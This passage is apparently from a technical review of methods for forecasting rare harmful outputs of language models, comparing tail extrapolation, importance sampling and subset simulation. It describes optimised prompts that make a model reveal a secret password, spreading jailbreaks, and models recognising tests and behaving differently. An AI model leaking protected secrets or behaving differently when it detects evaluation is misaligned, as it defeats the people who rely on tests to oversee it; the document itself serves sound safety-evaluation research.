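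Schwarzer and Niekum then tried changing the language model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small fit set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the fit set to the deployment set. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a version that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

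They also forecast with a GPD fitted to the ten highest scores, which is the closest published test of forecasting with a free shape parameter on a language model. But they report only how much training improved the GPD's forecasts, not how accurate those forecasts were. It remains unknown whether a GPD with a free shape would have beaten the straight line on an ordinary model.

Other work from 2026 addresses neighbouring problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, which could make query risks cheaper to measure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates over repeated attempts at the same harmful request. It assumes that the success probability θ of a single attempt varies between requests according to a beta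 distribution with parameters α and β. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then

1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. This model uses one curve for all requests, so, like the Gaussian, it has no separate parameters for the tail.

### Average error and calibration

None of these forecasts came with an interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Their published errors allow a rough check of how intervals would have performed. For the worst misuse query, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk, so a "95% interval" extending a factor of ten in each direction would have been too narrow. In the most favourable case they highlight, with 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

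The misses were also large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.67 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. Some of these misses may not matter, because the risks in these experiments go down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and a forecast of 10⁻³⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁴ would not change any decision.

A very small average error can also be misleading. For misaligned actions, the average error was only 0.06 powers of ten, but many of the risks were close to 1, where large errors on a log scale are hard to make. For example, a forecast of 0.5 for a risk of 1 is off by only 0.3 powers of ten. The average error was 0.19 on the questions that need a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the evaluation had a risk above 0.5.

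With ten scores, even a maximum likelihood estimate of an exponential tail's scale has a standard error of about 32%. The worked forecast of 17% for the worst of 100,000 queries would then have a 95% interval from about 1% to 48%. A realistic interval would be wider, because this one is based on an exactly exponential tail.

Jones and colleagues expect an unbiased method to underestimate 50% of the time, and the line did so 34% of the time for the Claude models. But the line forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n queries will exceed even a perfect forecast of that level about 63% of the time. The forecasts for the Claude models were therefore more biased toward overestimates than the comparison with 50% suggests. Those for the open-weight models were often far too low, so an evaluator could not correct both with the same adjustment.

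The longest-range test also has few independent outcomes. With 100,000 queries per substance, there is room for only one deployment set of 90,000, so 19 substances and four models give at most 76 outcomes for each evaluation size. If the forecasts had come with correct 99% intervals, fewer than one of the 76 outcomes would fall outside them on average, so the sample is too small to distinguish correct intervals from ones that miss twice as often.

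The tests do not extrapolate over the distances that matter most. The longest forecasts of the worst query went from 100 queries to 90,000. The aggregate forecasts went up to 500,000, but they drew repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so no riskier query could appear. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But from 1,000 evaluation queries, a billion is about three times as far on that plot as 90,000. In the worked forecast, the standard error of the predicted score would more than double over that distance, and any bend in the true tail could take it further from the line. Wu and Hilton tested probabilities of one in a million and below, but only with a Gaussian tail, which did little better than a constant. No published test of a threshold tail on a language model appears to have reached one query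 in a million.

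## Why forecasts miss, including harms absent from the sample

The straight-line forecasts for the Claude models were too high more often than too low, while those for some open-weight models were too low by a factor of more than 100. To find out where such errors come from, Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the forecast into parts:

forecast worst score − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

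A positive error means the forecast was too high. The rank term comes from assuming that the highest scores lie exactly where their ranks suggest, and the curvature term comes from a tail that bends. The occupancy term comes from a rare, severe kind of failure that is in the deployment set but not in the fit set. The formula assumes both sets are independent random samples of the same prompts. The remainder is small only if the tail is smooth and nearly straight.

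### Errors on a perfectly straight tail

If the tail is exactly exponential with scale σ, the score rises by σ each time prompts become e (about 2.7) times rarer, so a plot of score against the logarithm of rarity is a straight line. The forecast still misses because the ten highest scores in a random sample do not fall exactly on that line. In large samples, the average error in units of σ depends only on the number of scores used and the ratio of deployment size to fit size. With ten scores, the forecast is too high on average.

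| Deployment size ÷ fit size | Average excess over the actual worst score | Average excess over the level that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28σ | 0.86σ |
| 10 | 0.79σ | 1.37σ |
| 100 | 1.53σ | 2.10σ |
| 1,000 | 2.26σ | 2.83σ |

Part of the excess comes from the exceedance probabilities the method assigns. It gives the highest score a probability of 1/(m + 1) and the next 2/(m + 1), so their logarithms differ by log 2, or 0.69, while the true difference averages 1. The method also fits a line for log S against the scores and solves for the score where the line reaches 1/n. Random scatter in the scores flattens the line, so it reaches 1/n at a higher score. Together, these effects make the forecast score rise about 32% too fast, on average, as outputs get rarer.

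The worked forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 had a fitted scale of 0.205. If that is the true scale, the average excess is 1.53 × 0.205, or 0.31. Lowering the forecast score by that amount would reduce the forecast risk from 17% to about 9%.

The errors that Jones and colleagues report for misuse do not grow with deployment size in this way. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error was 1.29 powers of ten for 10,000 deployment queries and 1.21 for 90,000, although the expected excess in the score nearly doubles. This is probably because they measured errors in the logarithm of the risk. The score squeezes small risks together, so a score error of 0.2 changes a risk of 17% by a factor of only 1.4 but changes a tiny risk by a much larger factor. The worst risk rises with deployment size, so the same score error produces a smaller error in the logarithm of the risk.

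Random variation is larger than the average excess. A forecast from 44 prompts to 891 is too high by 1.0σ on average, but its typical error is 3.2σ, so many individual forecasts are too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes the average excess exactly when the tail is straight. For this forecast, it means reading the line at the level that about one prompt in 420 exceeds, instead of one in 891, and it lowers the typical error only to 2.7σ. No forecast based only on the ten highest scores that adjusts to their location and spread can have a typical error below about 2.3σ.

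### Tails that bend

If the tail is heavier than exponential, the score rises faster and faster with rarity, so a straight-line forecast is too low. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter.

For a GPD tail with a shape of 0.1, a line fitted to the ten highest scores would fall about 0.6σ short at ten times the fit size and 3.9σ short at 1,000 times, ignoring random scatter. (Here σ is the scale at the level that one prompt in m exceeds.) The rank term raises the forecast by an average of 0.79σ at ten times the fit size and 2.26σ at 1,000 times. The method would therefore tend to forecast slightly too high at ten times the fit size and too low at 1,000 times, so a short-range test can give the wrong sign for the error of a long-range forecast. With a shape of −0.1, both terms raise the forecast.

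A GPD can follow this kind of bend, and Schwarzer and Niekum predict that it would reduce the curvature error if its shape is estimated correctly. But with only ten exceedances, the shape estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, three times the bend in this example. Lowering the threshold would include more scores but can add bias.

### A failure type missing from the sample

Suppose that 0.15% of prompts belong to a type that nearly always makes the model fail. A fit set of 100 prompts contains 0.15 of them on average, and a deployment set of 2,000 contains three. The fit set has an 86% chance (0.9985^100) of containing none, and the deployment set has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Both happen in about 82% of cases.

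Suppose the common prompts have an exponential tail on Jones and colleagues' scale, so that one prompt in N scores above −3 + 0.3 log N. Among 2,000 common prompts, one is expected to score above −0.72, which is a query risk of 13%. Suppose also that every prompt of the rare type has a risk of 95%, which is a score of 3. An analyst who estimated the common tail perfectly would forecast a worst risk of about 13%, but the actual worst risk would usually be 95%.

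The forecast share of very risky prompts is even further off. The common tail predicts that one prompt in 75,000 has a risk above 50%, but the true figure is about one in 660.

The occupancy term is the gap in the deployment set between the highest score among rare-type prompts and the highest score among common prompts. It is zero if the common prompts have the higher score. If rare-type prompts had a risk of only 2%, missing them would not affect the forecast of the worst risk.

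Schwarzer and Niekum predict that a GPD would not reduce the occupancy term, because the fit has no information about a type absent from the sample. The same argument applies to every splice. When a fit set contains no prompts of the rare type, its scores have exactly the distribution they would have if the type did not exist. Any calculation that uses only those scores gives the same range of answers whether or not the type exists, whatever its body model or threshold rule. A Bayesian analysis can allow for unseen failures, but only through its prior.

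A correction learned from earlier forecasts has a similar weakness. It can add the average past gap to a new forecast, but it doesn't show which new fit sets are missing harms, because the forecast looks the same either way.

A larger fit set helps. If a type makes up 0.15% of prompts, a fit set of about 2,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. That is still too few for a stable forecast, because a single rare prompt among the ten highest scores can shift the whole fitted line. The ten highest scores will mostly come from the rare type only when the fit set contains many more than ten such prompts, which here means well over 7,000 prompts in total. For a type that makes up one in a million prompts, the fit set would need well over ten million.

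### Errors on real chat data

These terms are harder to separate on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took the opening prompts of English conversations in WildChat and scored them, or the responses to them, in five ways: the length of the response, its toxicity according to Detoxify, the log-probability that a response begins with an offensive word, and the mean and total negative log-likelihood of the response's tokens according to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The last two measure how improbable the response is.

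They repeatedly drew random fit and deployment sets (5,000 and 50,000 prompts in the main analysis) and fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each fit set. The table gives the average error in units of the tail's slope at the edge of the fit set. The deployment set is always ten times as large as the fit set, so a straight tail would give an average error of about 0.79 throughout the table.

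| Score | 1,000 fit prompts | 5,000 fit prompts | 25,000 fit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Detoxify toxicity | 1.09 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| Offensive first word | −2.53 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Total negative log-likelihood | 1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

In the main analysis, the forecast was too high on average for every score except total negative log-likelihood. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that length, toxicity and the offensive-word score have upper limits that the deployment set approaches but the fit set does not. The scores would then level off while the forecast line keeps rising. Samples from a uniform distribution, which does have an upper limit, also produced a large positive remainder.

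The evidence for this explanation is limited. As the size of the fit set changes, the averages rise and fall by more than the explanation can account for, and Schwarzer and Niekum say that this check cannot confirm the explanation. The split between curvature and remainder is also unstable. For response length, widening the window used to estimate the curvature changed the curvature term from −4.71 to +2.48, while the total stayed near 1.85.

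Forecasts of total negative log-likelihood also varied widely. With 25,000 fit prompts, the middle 80% of their errors spanned at least 2,900 units, so a single forecast could be much too high or much too low.

The offensive-word score is the most similar to the score used in the forecasts for eleven open-weight models. Those forecasts used 44 prompts and were often far too low. With the offensive-word score, the error was also negative when the fit set was small, but it was strongly positive when the fit set was large. A correction factor learned at one sample size could therefore make the forecast worse at another.

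Fitting the line to more scores did not reliably help either. As the number of scores rose from 10 to 500, the average error for response length went from positive to −1.51, roughly as expected for a straight tail. For average negative log-likelihood, the average error rose from 1.13 to 6.65, probably because the wider range of scores included more of the bend.

### Training the model to be predictable

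The size of these terms depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to reduce the forecast error. They did this in two settings they built, where a rare, severe kind of failure is usually missing from the fit set.

In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B has a secret password in its system prompt and instructions never to reveal it. A prompt's risk is the probability that the model's next token is the password. Most prompts are moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% end in a string of characters chosen by an optimisation algorithm to make the model reveal the password. A fit set of 44 prompts usually has none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually has at least one.

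Before training, the mean squared error of the forecast for new passwords was 3.08, measured in powers of ten, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57. Training lowered the squared error to 0.07, which reduced the typical error to a factor of 1.8. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the leak probability without regard to the forecast, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. An earlier version of the paper reported a reduction of about 16-fold for ordinary training because of a mistake in computing its forecasts. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

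The gridworld is a simple navigation task on an 8 × 8 grid. About 0.15% of layouts contain many traps, and the rest have none. A fit set of 96 layouts therefore has 0.15 trapped layouts on average, while a deployment set of 1,920 has about three. The risk score is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route.

| Method in the gridworld | Reduction in squared forecast error | With a correction learned from other forecasts |
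|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 6 |
| Training for higher reward | 15 | 26 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14 | 52 |

Training for an accurate forecast also cut the worst loss to less than a third of its original value, so the forecast and the model's safety improved together in both settings. This required a constraint, because training can also correct a forecast that is too low by making the model worse on the fit set or by making it leak almost everywhere. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a constraint in an earlier version of the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk.

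An accurate forecast can also come from a broken model. In a first attempt on toxic WildChat prompts, training cut the forecast error of a 4-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 200, but the trained models had collapsed. Schwarzer and Niekum tried 16 ordinary prompts on several of them. None got a usable answer, and most of the output was strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour had been computed on the wrong token. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method. The later version that changed the model very little avoided the collapse, but its gains, already described, were much smaller.

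The largest fine-tuned models had 8 billion parameters, and the risk scores covered one token or one short episode. Schwarzer and Niekum also sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

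The more basic limit is that the deployment sets used in training contained the rare failures. The final test used new passwords and layouts but the same types of failure. The method can make a known type of failure easier to forecast from a small sample, which is useful if a developer has to make many such forecasts. It has not been shown to work for types of failure missing from the training sets.

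### Prompts that cluster

All of these forecasts treat prompts as independent, but real prompts come in groups, as when many people ask about the same news story or paste the same jailbreak. Clustering changes the worst score and makes a sample less informative, though it does not change the expected share of prompts above a given score.

A formula in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes the assumption explicit. It gives the probability that at least one of n prompts has a query risk above a level τ as

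1 − P(query risk ≤ τ)ⁿ.

The paper applies the formula to 7,725 prompts, made from 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Suppose one query in 1,000 has a risk above τ. If the 7,725 prompts were independent, the probability that at least one is above τ would be 99.96%. If all the paraphrases of a query had the same risk, there would be only 309 independent cases, and the probability would be 27%. So if the tail is known, treating paraphrases of the same query as independent makes this forecast too high.

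Clustering can also make forecasts too low when the tail has to be estimated. If a failure type affects 0.15% of queries, a sample of 7,725 independent queries would almost never miss it, but one of 309 queries would miss it 63% of the time, however many paraphrases each query has. Intervals that treat the paraphrases as independent will also be too narrow.

Clusters can also make a test overstate a forecast's accuracy. Randomly assigning 30% of individual prompts to the fit set and 70% to the deployment set would put paraphrases of nearly every query in both. The test would then measure how well the forecast works for new wordings of familiar queries. Keeping each query's paraphrases together gives a fairer test of new queries, and bootstrapping whole clusters gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty, but neither step adds the clusters missing from the sample.

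### Users who search for failures

A forecast based on ordinary prompts is usually too low for users who try to make a model fail. If they only try more ordinary prompts, the analyst can count their attempts as a larger n. But users who learn from each attempt, or use an algorithm to improve a prompt, soon produce prompts outside the distribution that the sample came from. In the password game, the leak probability never exceeded 0.007 for the mildest family of prompts, but with optimised prompts it exceeded 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords.

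A successful attack can also spread. Suppose one prompt in a million uses an attack that works half the time, so it causes harm once in two million prompts. If someone posts the attack online and one prompt in 10,000 then uses it, the rate of harm rises to one in 20,000, even though the model has not changed.

A partial remedy is to treat attacks as a separate group, or stratum. Even if attacks are too rare to appear in a random sample, red-teamers can produce enough of them to estimate how often they succeed. The evaluator can then report the harm rate for several assumed shares of attack traffic. The estimate will still be too low if real attackers find a method that the red-teamers missed.

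### Changed traffic

Even without attackers, the prompts a model receives after release may differ from those in the test. The forecast is too low if high-risk prompts become more common and too high if they become rarer. Jones and colleagues could not detect this error in their tests because they drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same pool.

Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest family of password prompts and used it to forecast for the other families. The mean squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 5,000. Forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases. Fine-tuning with the same mismatch between the fit and deployment sets reduced the mean squared error to 0.46, a typical error of a factor of 4.7. The fine-tuning required samples of the new traffic, so this result is weak evidence about changes that nobody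 expects.

A forecast can miss even when the old and new prompts look similar overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have very different tails. In their construction, the scores used to fit the model follow an exponential distribution with a scale of 1, and the deployment scores add a tiny second group at very high values. If that group makes up two prompts in a million, the level that one prompt in a million exceeds can be 10 units higher at deployment, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is at most 0.00003.

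A limit on how much the tail can change is more useful. If, for every high threshold, scores above it are at most ρ times as common after release as in the test, multiplying the estimated tail probability by ρ accounts for the change. To forecast the worst score among n prompts, the analyst uses ρn in place of n. The analyst must base ρ on knowledge of the users, and ρ does not account for errors in the fitted curve.

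Stratifying by prompt type helps when the mix of known types changes. Suppose everyday prompts cause a harm once in 10 million uses and chemistry prompts once in 100,000. If 1% of test prompts concern chemistry, the overall rate is about one in 5 million. If that share rises to 10%, the rate becomes about one in 920,000, and the evaluator can calculate this without grading anything new. But each type needs its own tail estimate. Dividing 200 exceedances among ten types leaves about 20 for each, and the evaluator cannot reweight a type that has no prompts in the sample.

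### Updated models

An estimate made for one version of a model can be too high or too low for the next, because the tail changes. Improvement on ordinary prompts doesn't reliably predict improvement on the worst ones. In the password game, the version of training that changed the model least lowered the median leak probability by 6.2 orders of magnitude but the highest by only 2.6. For one password, the highest leak probability fell from 0.38 to 0.000013, but the probability rose on 33 of the 935 prompts, on one of them by a factor of about 150.

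Updating a model to fix the failures found in testing may make its forecast less accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum predict that training only on the fit set can lower the fitted line while leaving a failure type absent from that set as dangerous as before. The forecast would then fall further below the true worst risk. They did not test this prediction, but they saw a related problem when they kept the same fit and deployment prompts throughout training. The model learned those particular prompts, and the forecast error was orders of magnitude larger on new prompts than on the training sets.

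Rescoring and refitting after each update corrects for changes in the failure types in the sample. Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but if the developer has trained on those prompts, the refitted estimate will probably be too low and the evaluator needs fresh ones.

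## Sampling rare outputs instead of extrapolating

An evaluator can try to produce the rare outputs and estimate how often they would normally occur, instead of extending a curve past the data. One way is to sample outputs normally and count the harmful ones. Importance sampling and subset simulation make harmful outputs common during the test, then correct the estimate to account for this. None of these methods assumes a shape for the tail, but they make other assumptions, and some need much more access to the model.

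### Counting with exact bounds

If x of n independent outputs are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives bounds on the harm rate without a normal approximation. The 95% lower bound L is the rate at which x or more harmful outputs would occur with probability 2.5%. The upper bound U is the rate at which x or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%:

Σ C(n, k) L^k (1 − L)^(n − k) = 0.025, summing over k from x to n,

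Σ C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n − k) = 0.025, summing over k from 0 to x.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. If none of the n outputs is harmful, L is zero and U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The table gives the bounds for a test of 10,000 outputs.

| Harmful outputs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 395,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 540 |

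When a test finds no harmful outputs, the upper bound of this interval is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three, because the interval is two-sided.

The lower bound stays at zero until a harmful output appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) raises it by searching for harmful answers to a single prompt. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of reaching a branch is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Suppose the first three tokens of an answer, with probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.005, make it harmful whatever follows. The query risk is then at least 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.005, or 1 in 100,000. Any other harmful branch adds to this bound.

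After generating roughly 1,000 tokens, the search proved that a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had at least about a 1 in 750,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about robbing a bank. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so its interval for that chance ran from zero to 10%. The search does not lower that upper limit, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Some of its lower bounds were too low to be useful, such as 4 in 10^34 for another prompt and model.

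### Counting on realistic conversations

A count is most useful when the test resembles actual use. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes recent conversations, removes everything after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders label the replies, and the share with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. The same graders then label real replies after release, so OpenAI can check the forecast.

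OpenAI reports that the simulation's predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused problems before. The simulation was more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor in only 11 of 20 categories, and was not more accurate on average.

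Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded, which more conversations would not fix. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

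Rarity also limits what sampling can detect. To be confident of noticing a new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues required it to appear at least ten times in about 700,000 replies with high probability, which means a rate of about 1 in 35,000. For rarer failures, they suggest a form of importance sampling: choosing risky conversations more often and then correcting for that choice.

### Importance sampling

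Importance sampling can also be applied to the answers to a single prompt. The evaluator draws answers from a proposal, a distribution in which the harm is more common than in the model under test. Each answer x gets a weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the tested model and q its probability under the proposal. With k answers, the estimated query risk is

(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The average of this estimate over repeated samples equals the true risk, provided that the proposal can produce every harmful answer the tested model can.

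Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the proposal are harmful. Eighty have a weight of 0.0004 and twenty have a weight of 0.0009. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise, and 500 ordinary answers would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average.

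Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. A test with one answer per request would therefore miss most of the requests that carry some risk.

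Their proposal was a modified version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They chose its settings in a preliminary run to keep the variance of the estimates low. They could then estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Overall, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. When they repeated the test for flattery and invented facts, the advantage was largest for the rarest behaviours. Importance sampling also gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's comparison of methods for rare tokens.

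The saving is far smaller than in the invented example, probably because real weights vary much more. The reference estimates were also imprecise. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains about one harmful answer, so the interval in the table above is wide. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the reference sample contained no harmful answer. Their method also produced some much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, but this comparison does not test their accuracy.

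The method requires the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most commercial models. It also depends on an automated judge, which can raise false alarms, as described earlier.

### Proposals that miss a failure

A proposal can make harm common and still give a bad estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of an estimate from N answers as

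(μ²/N) [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where μ is the true risk and r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D is the variance of the harmful answers' weights divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if the proposal makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor. In the example above, r is 0.2 and D is 0.16, so the two terms are 4 and 0.8.

A sample can make D look small when it is very large. Suppose the harm takes two forms, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the tested model. The proposal produces the first form 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 will contain no case of the second form 99.5% of the time. The estimate will then be about half the true risk, and the weights will look stable. In the other 0.5% of samples, a single answer with a weight of 5 will make the estimate about 100 times too high, which brings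 the average over all samples up to the true risk.

One very large weight is a warning sign, but a proposal can miss some forms of the harm without producing any large weights. An evaluator can therefore compare estimates from several proposals. If one estimate is much higher than the others, its proposal may cover a form of the harm that the other proposals miss.

Yang and colleagues train the proposal to increase r while penalising it for concentrating on a few easily found answers. They tested this method on more than 300 events in two small models, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events in GPT-2 rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 answers were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time, on average. However, they chose events, such as the appearance of a particular token, because their probabilities could be checked. For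 a real harm, the evaluator would also need a signal that guides training toward every important form of it.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a score instead of a separate proposal model. They multiply the probability of each text by exp(−λφ), where φ is the text's score and the constant λ controls how strongly sampling favours extreme scores. To sample from this distribution, they repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version according to its score. They then combine samples from many values of λ and reweight them to recover the original distribution of scores, including its tails.

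They applied this method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, always starting from the same prompt. One score was a readability index, where high values mean difficult text. The method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens. The scores were strongly non-Gaussian, and many of the most extreme texts were long repetitions of a syllable instead of unusually difficult stories. A tail fitted to ordinary stories would contain little information about this kind of failure.

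The tail estimates were rough. Doubling the run length changed some of them by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to have the right order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes smoothly as a text gets closer to the event. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no cases of any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Subset simulation

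Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs, score the outputs, and set a threshold that the highest 10% exceed.
2. Use the inputs behind those 100 outputs as starting points. Make small random changes to them, following a rule that preserves the original distribution of inputs, and reject any change that takes the score back below the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 inputs whose outputs all exceed it.
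3. Set a higher threshold at the top 10% of this new set, and repeat until at least 10% of a set exceeds the harmful level, or nearly that many.
4. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold by the share of the final set that exceeds the harmful level.

Suppose the graded outputs from the earlier example really have an exponential tail. The thresholds would be at scores of about 3.6, 5.7, 8.0, 10.3 and 12.6. About 91 of the 1,000 outputs in the final set would exceed 15, which gives

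0.1⁵ × 0.091 = 1 in 1.1 million.

This takes 5,500 outputs, because each later set reuses 100 from the one before. A plain test of that size would contain 0.005 harmful outputs on average. The standard error would be about 23% if the outputs within each set were independent, but it is larger in practice because the new inputs resemble their starting points.

Unlike a GPD, the method samples the tail at every step. This helps when the tail changes shape, as it did in Eshra and colleagues' experiments with a version of subset simulation called RARETRAP. They measured how often artificial prompts led to extremely long or repetitive responses. RARETRAP turns a list of random numbers into a prompt, so it can change the prompt slightly by changing the numbers. It needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models too.

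For OLMo-3-7B, one response in 10 exceeded 479 tokens and one in 100 exceeded 992. An exponential tail through these two points would put the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens at about 1 in 10^39, but RARETRAP estimated it at 1 in 260. A likely reason is that a model that starts repeating itself often continues until it reaches the limit. An ordinary sample of 1,000 responses would usually reveal this, since about four would reach 20,000 tokens. If the loops were a thousand times rarer, a sample that size would almost certainly miss them.

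The published tests do not cover such rare events. The smallest estimated probability was about 1 in 4,300, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 producing a response of at least 6,000 tokens, and estimating it took 3,700 responses. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, and the two methods agreed in all of them. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

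The results also depend on how the method generates prompts. Using a different small model to generate them changed the estimated probability of severe repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from 5% to 0.09%. This is one reason for the earlier warning against treating the estimates as deployment rates. The estimates can still help compare models on the same set of prompts.

Subset simulation can miss a failure that has no milder versions, such as the separate group described earlier that makes up one output in 100,000. If inputs close to the ones that produce this group give ordinary scores, small changes to other high-scoring inputs might never lead to it. The estimate would then be as far off as one from a fitted tail. Tied scores can also cause errors. If ties leave 30% of a set at or above the threshold, multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.3 makes the estimate three times too low.

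### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with a spliced tail. The smallest probabilities come from tests on language models, with Jones and colleagues' straight-line forecasts used in place of the splice.

| Method | What it assumes | Access needed | Probability estimated | Smallest probability tested | How failure shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on realistic prompts | Test conversations resemble future ones | Realistic prompts and the model's replies | Overall harm rate | About 1 in 200,000 | Observed rates differ after release; a very rare harm may give no sign |
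| Importance sampling | The proposal covers every important form of the harm | Probabilities of whole answers, and usually the weights | Query risk of one prompt | About 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers; 1 in a billion for simpler events | A few very large weights, or no sign if the sample misses a form of the harm |
| Subset simulation | Small changes to high-scoring inputs can lead to the harm | Replies to chosen prompts | Share of prompts above a severity level | About 1 in 4,300 | Repeated runs disagree; an isolated failure may give no sign |
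| Spliced tail | The tail keeps its shape beyond the data | Severity scores | Share of outputs or prompts above a severity level | About 1 in 100,000, with an exponential tail | New data disagree, but only at levels common enough to count |

### Using sampled risks in a tail model

Importance sampling measures the risk of one prompt, but a deployed model receives many, and small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues estimated the risks of the paraphrases described earlier, which another model had written without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest rewrite. Ordinary sampling supported the general pattern. When this model answered each request 100 times, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared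 with 61% of the riskiest rewrites.

The evaluator therefore needs to know how risk varies between prompts, which a tail model can describe. Angell and colleagues take a first step with the formula given earlier for the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above a level τ. They estimate the share of prompts at or below τ directly from the evaluation set, without fitting a GPD or any other tail. With about 2,320 evaluation prompts, if exactly one is above τ, the forecast for about 5,410 new prompts is

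1 − (1 − 1/2,320)^5,410 = 90%.

If no evaluation prompt is above τ, the forecast is zero, however many new prompts there are. The forecasts were accurate when tested, but the set of new prompts was only about twice as large as the evaluation set and contained rewrites of the same requests.

A fitted tail could extend the forecast to higher risks and larger deployments, which is the strongest reason to combine the two approaches. Importance sampling would measure each prompt's risk, and the tail model would extrapolate only across prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences and key words that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on, but they did not test the combination.

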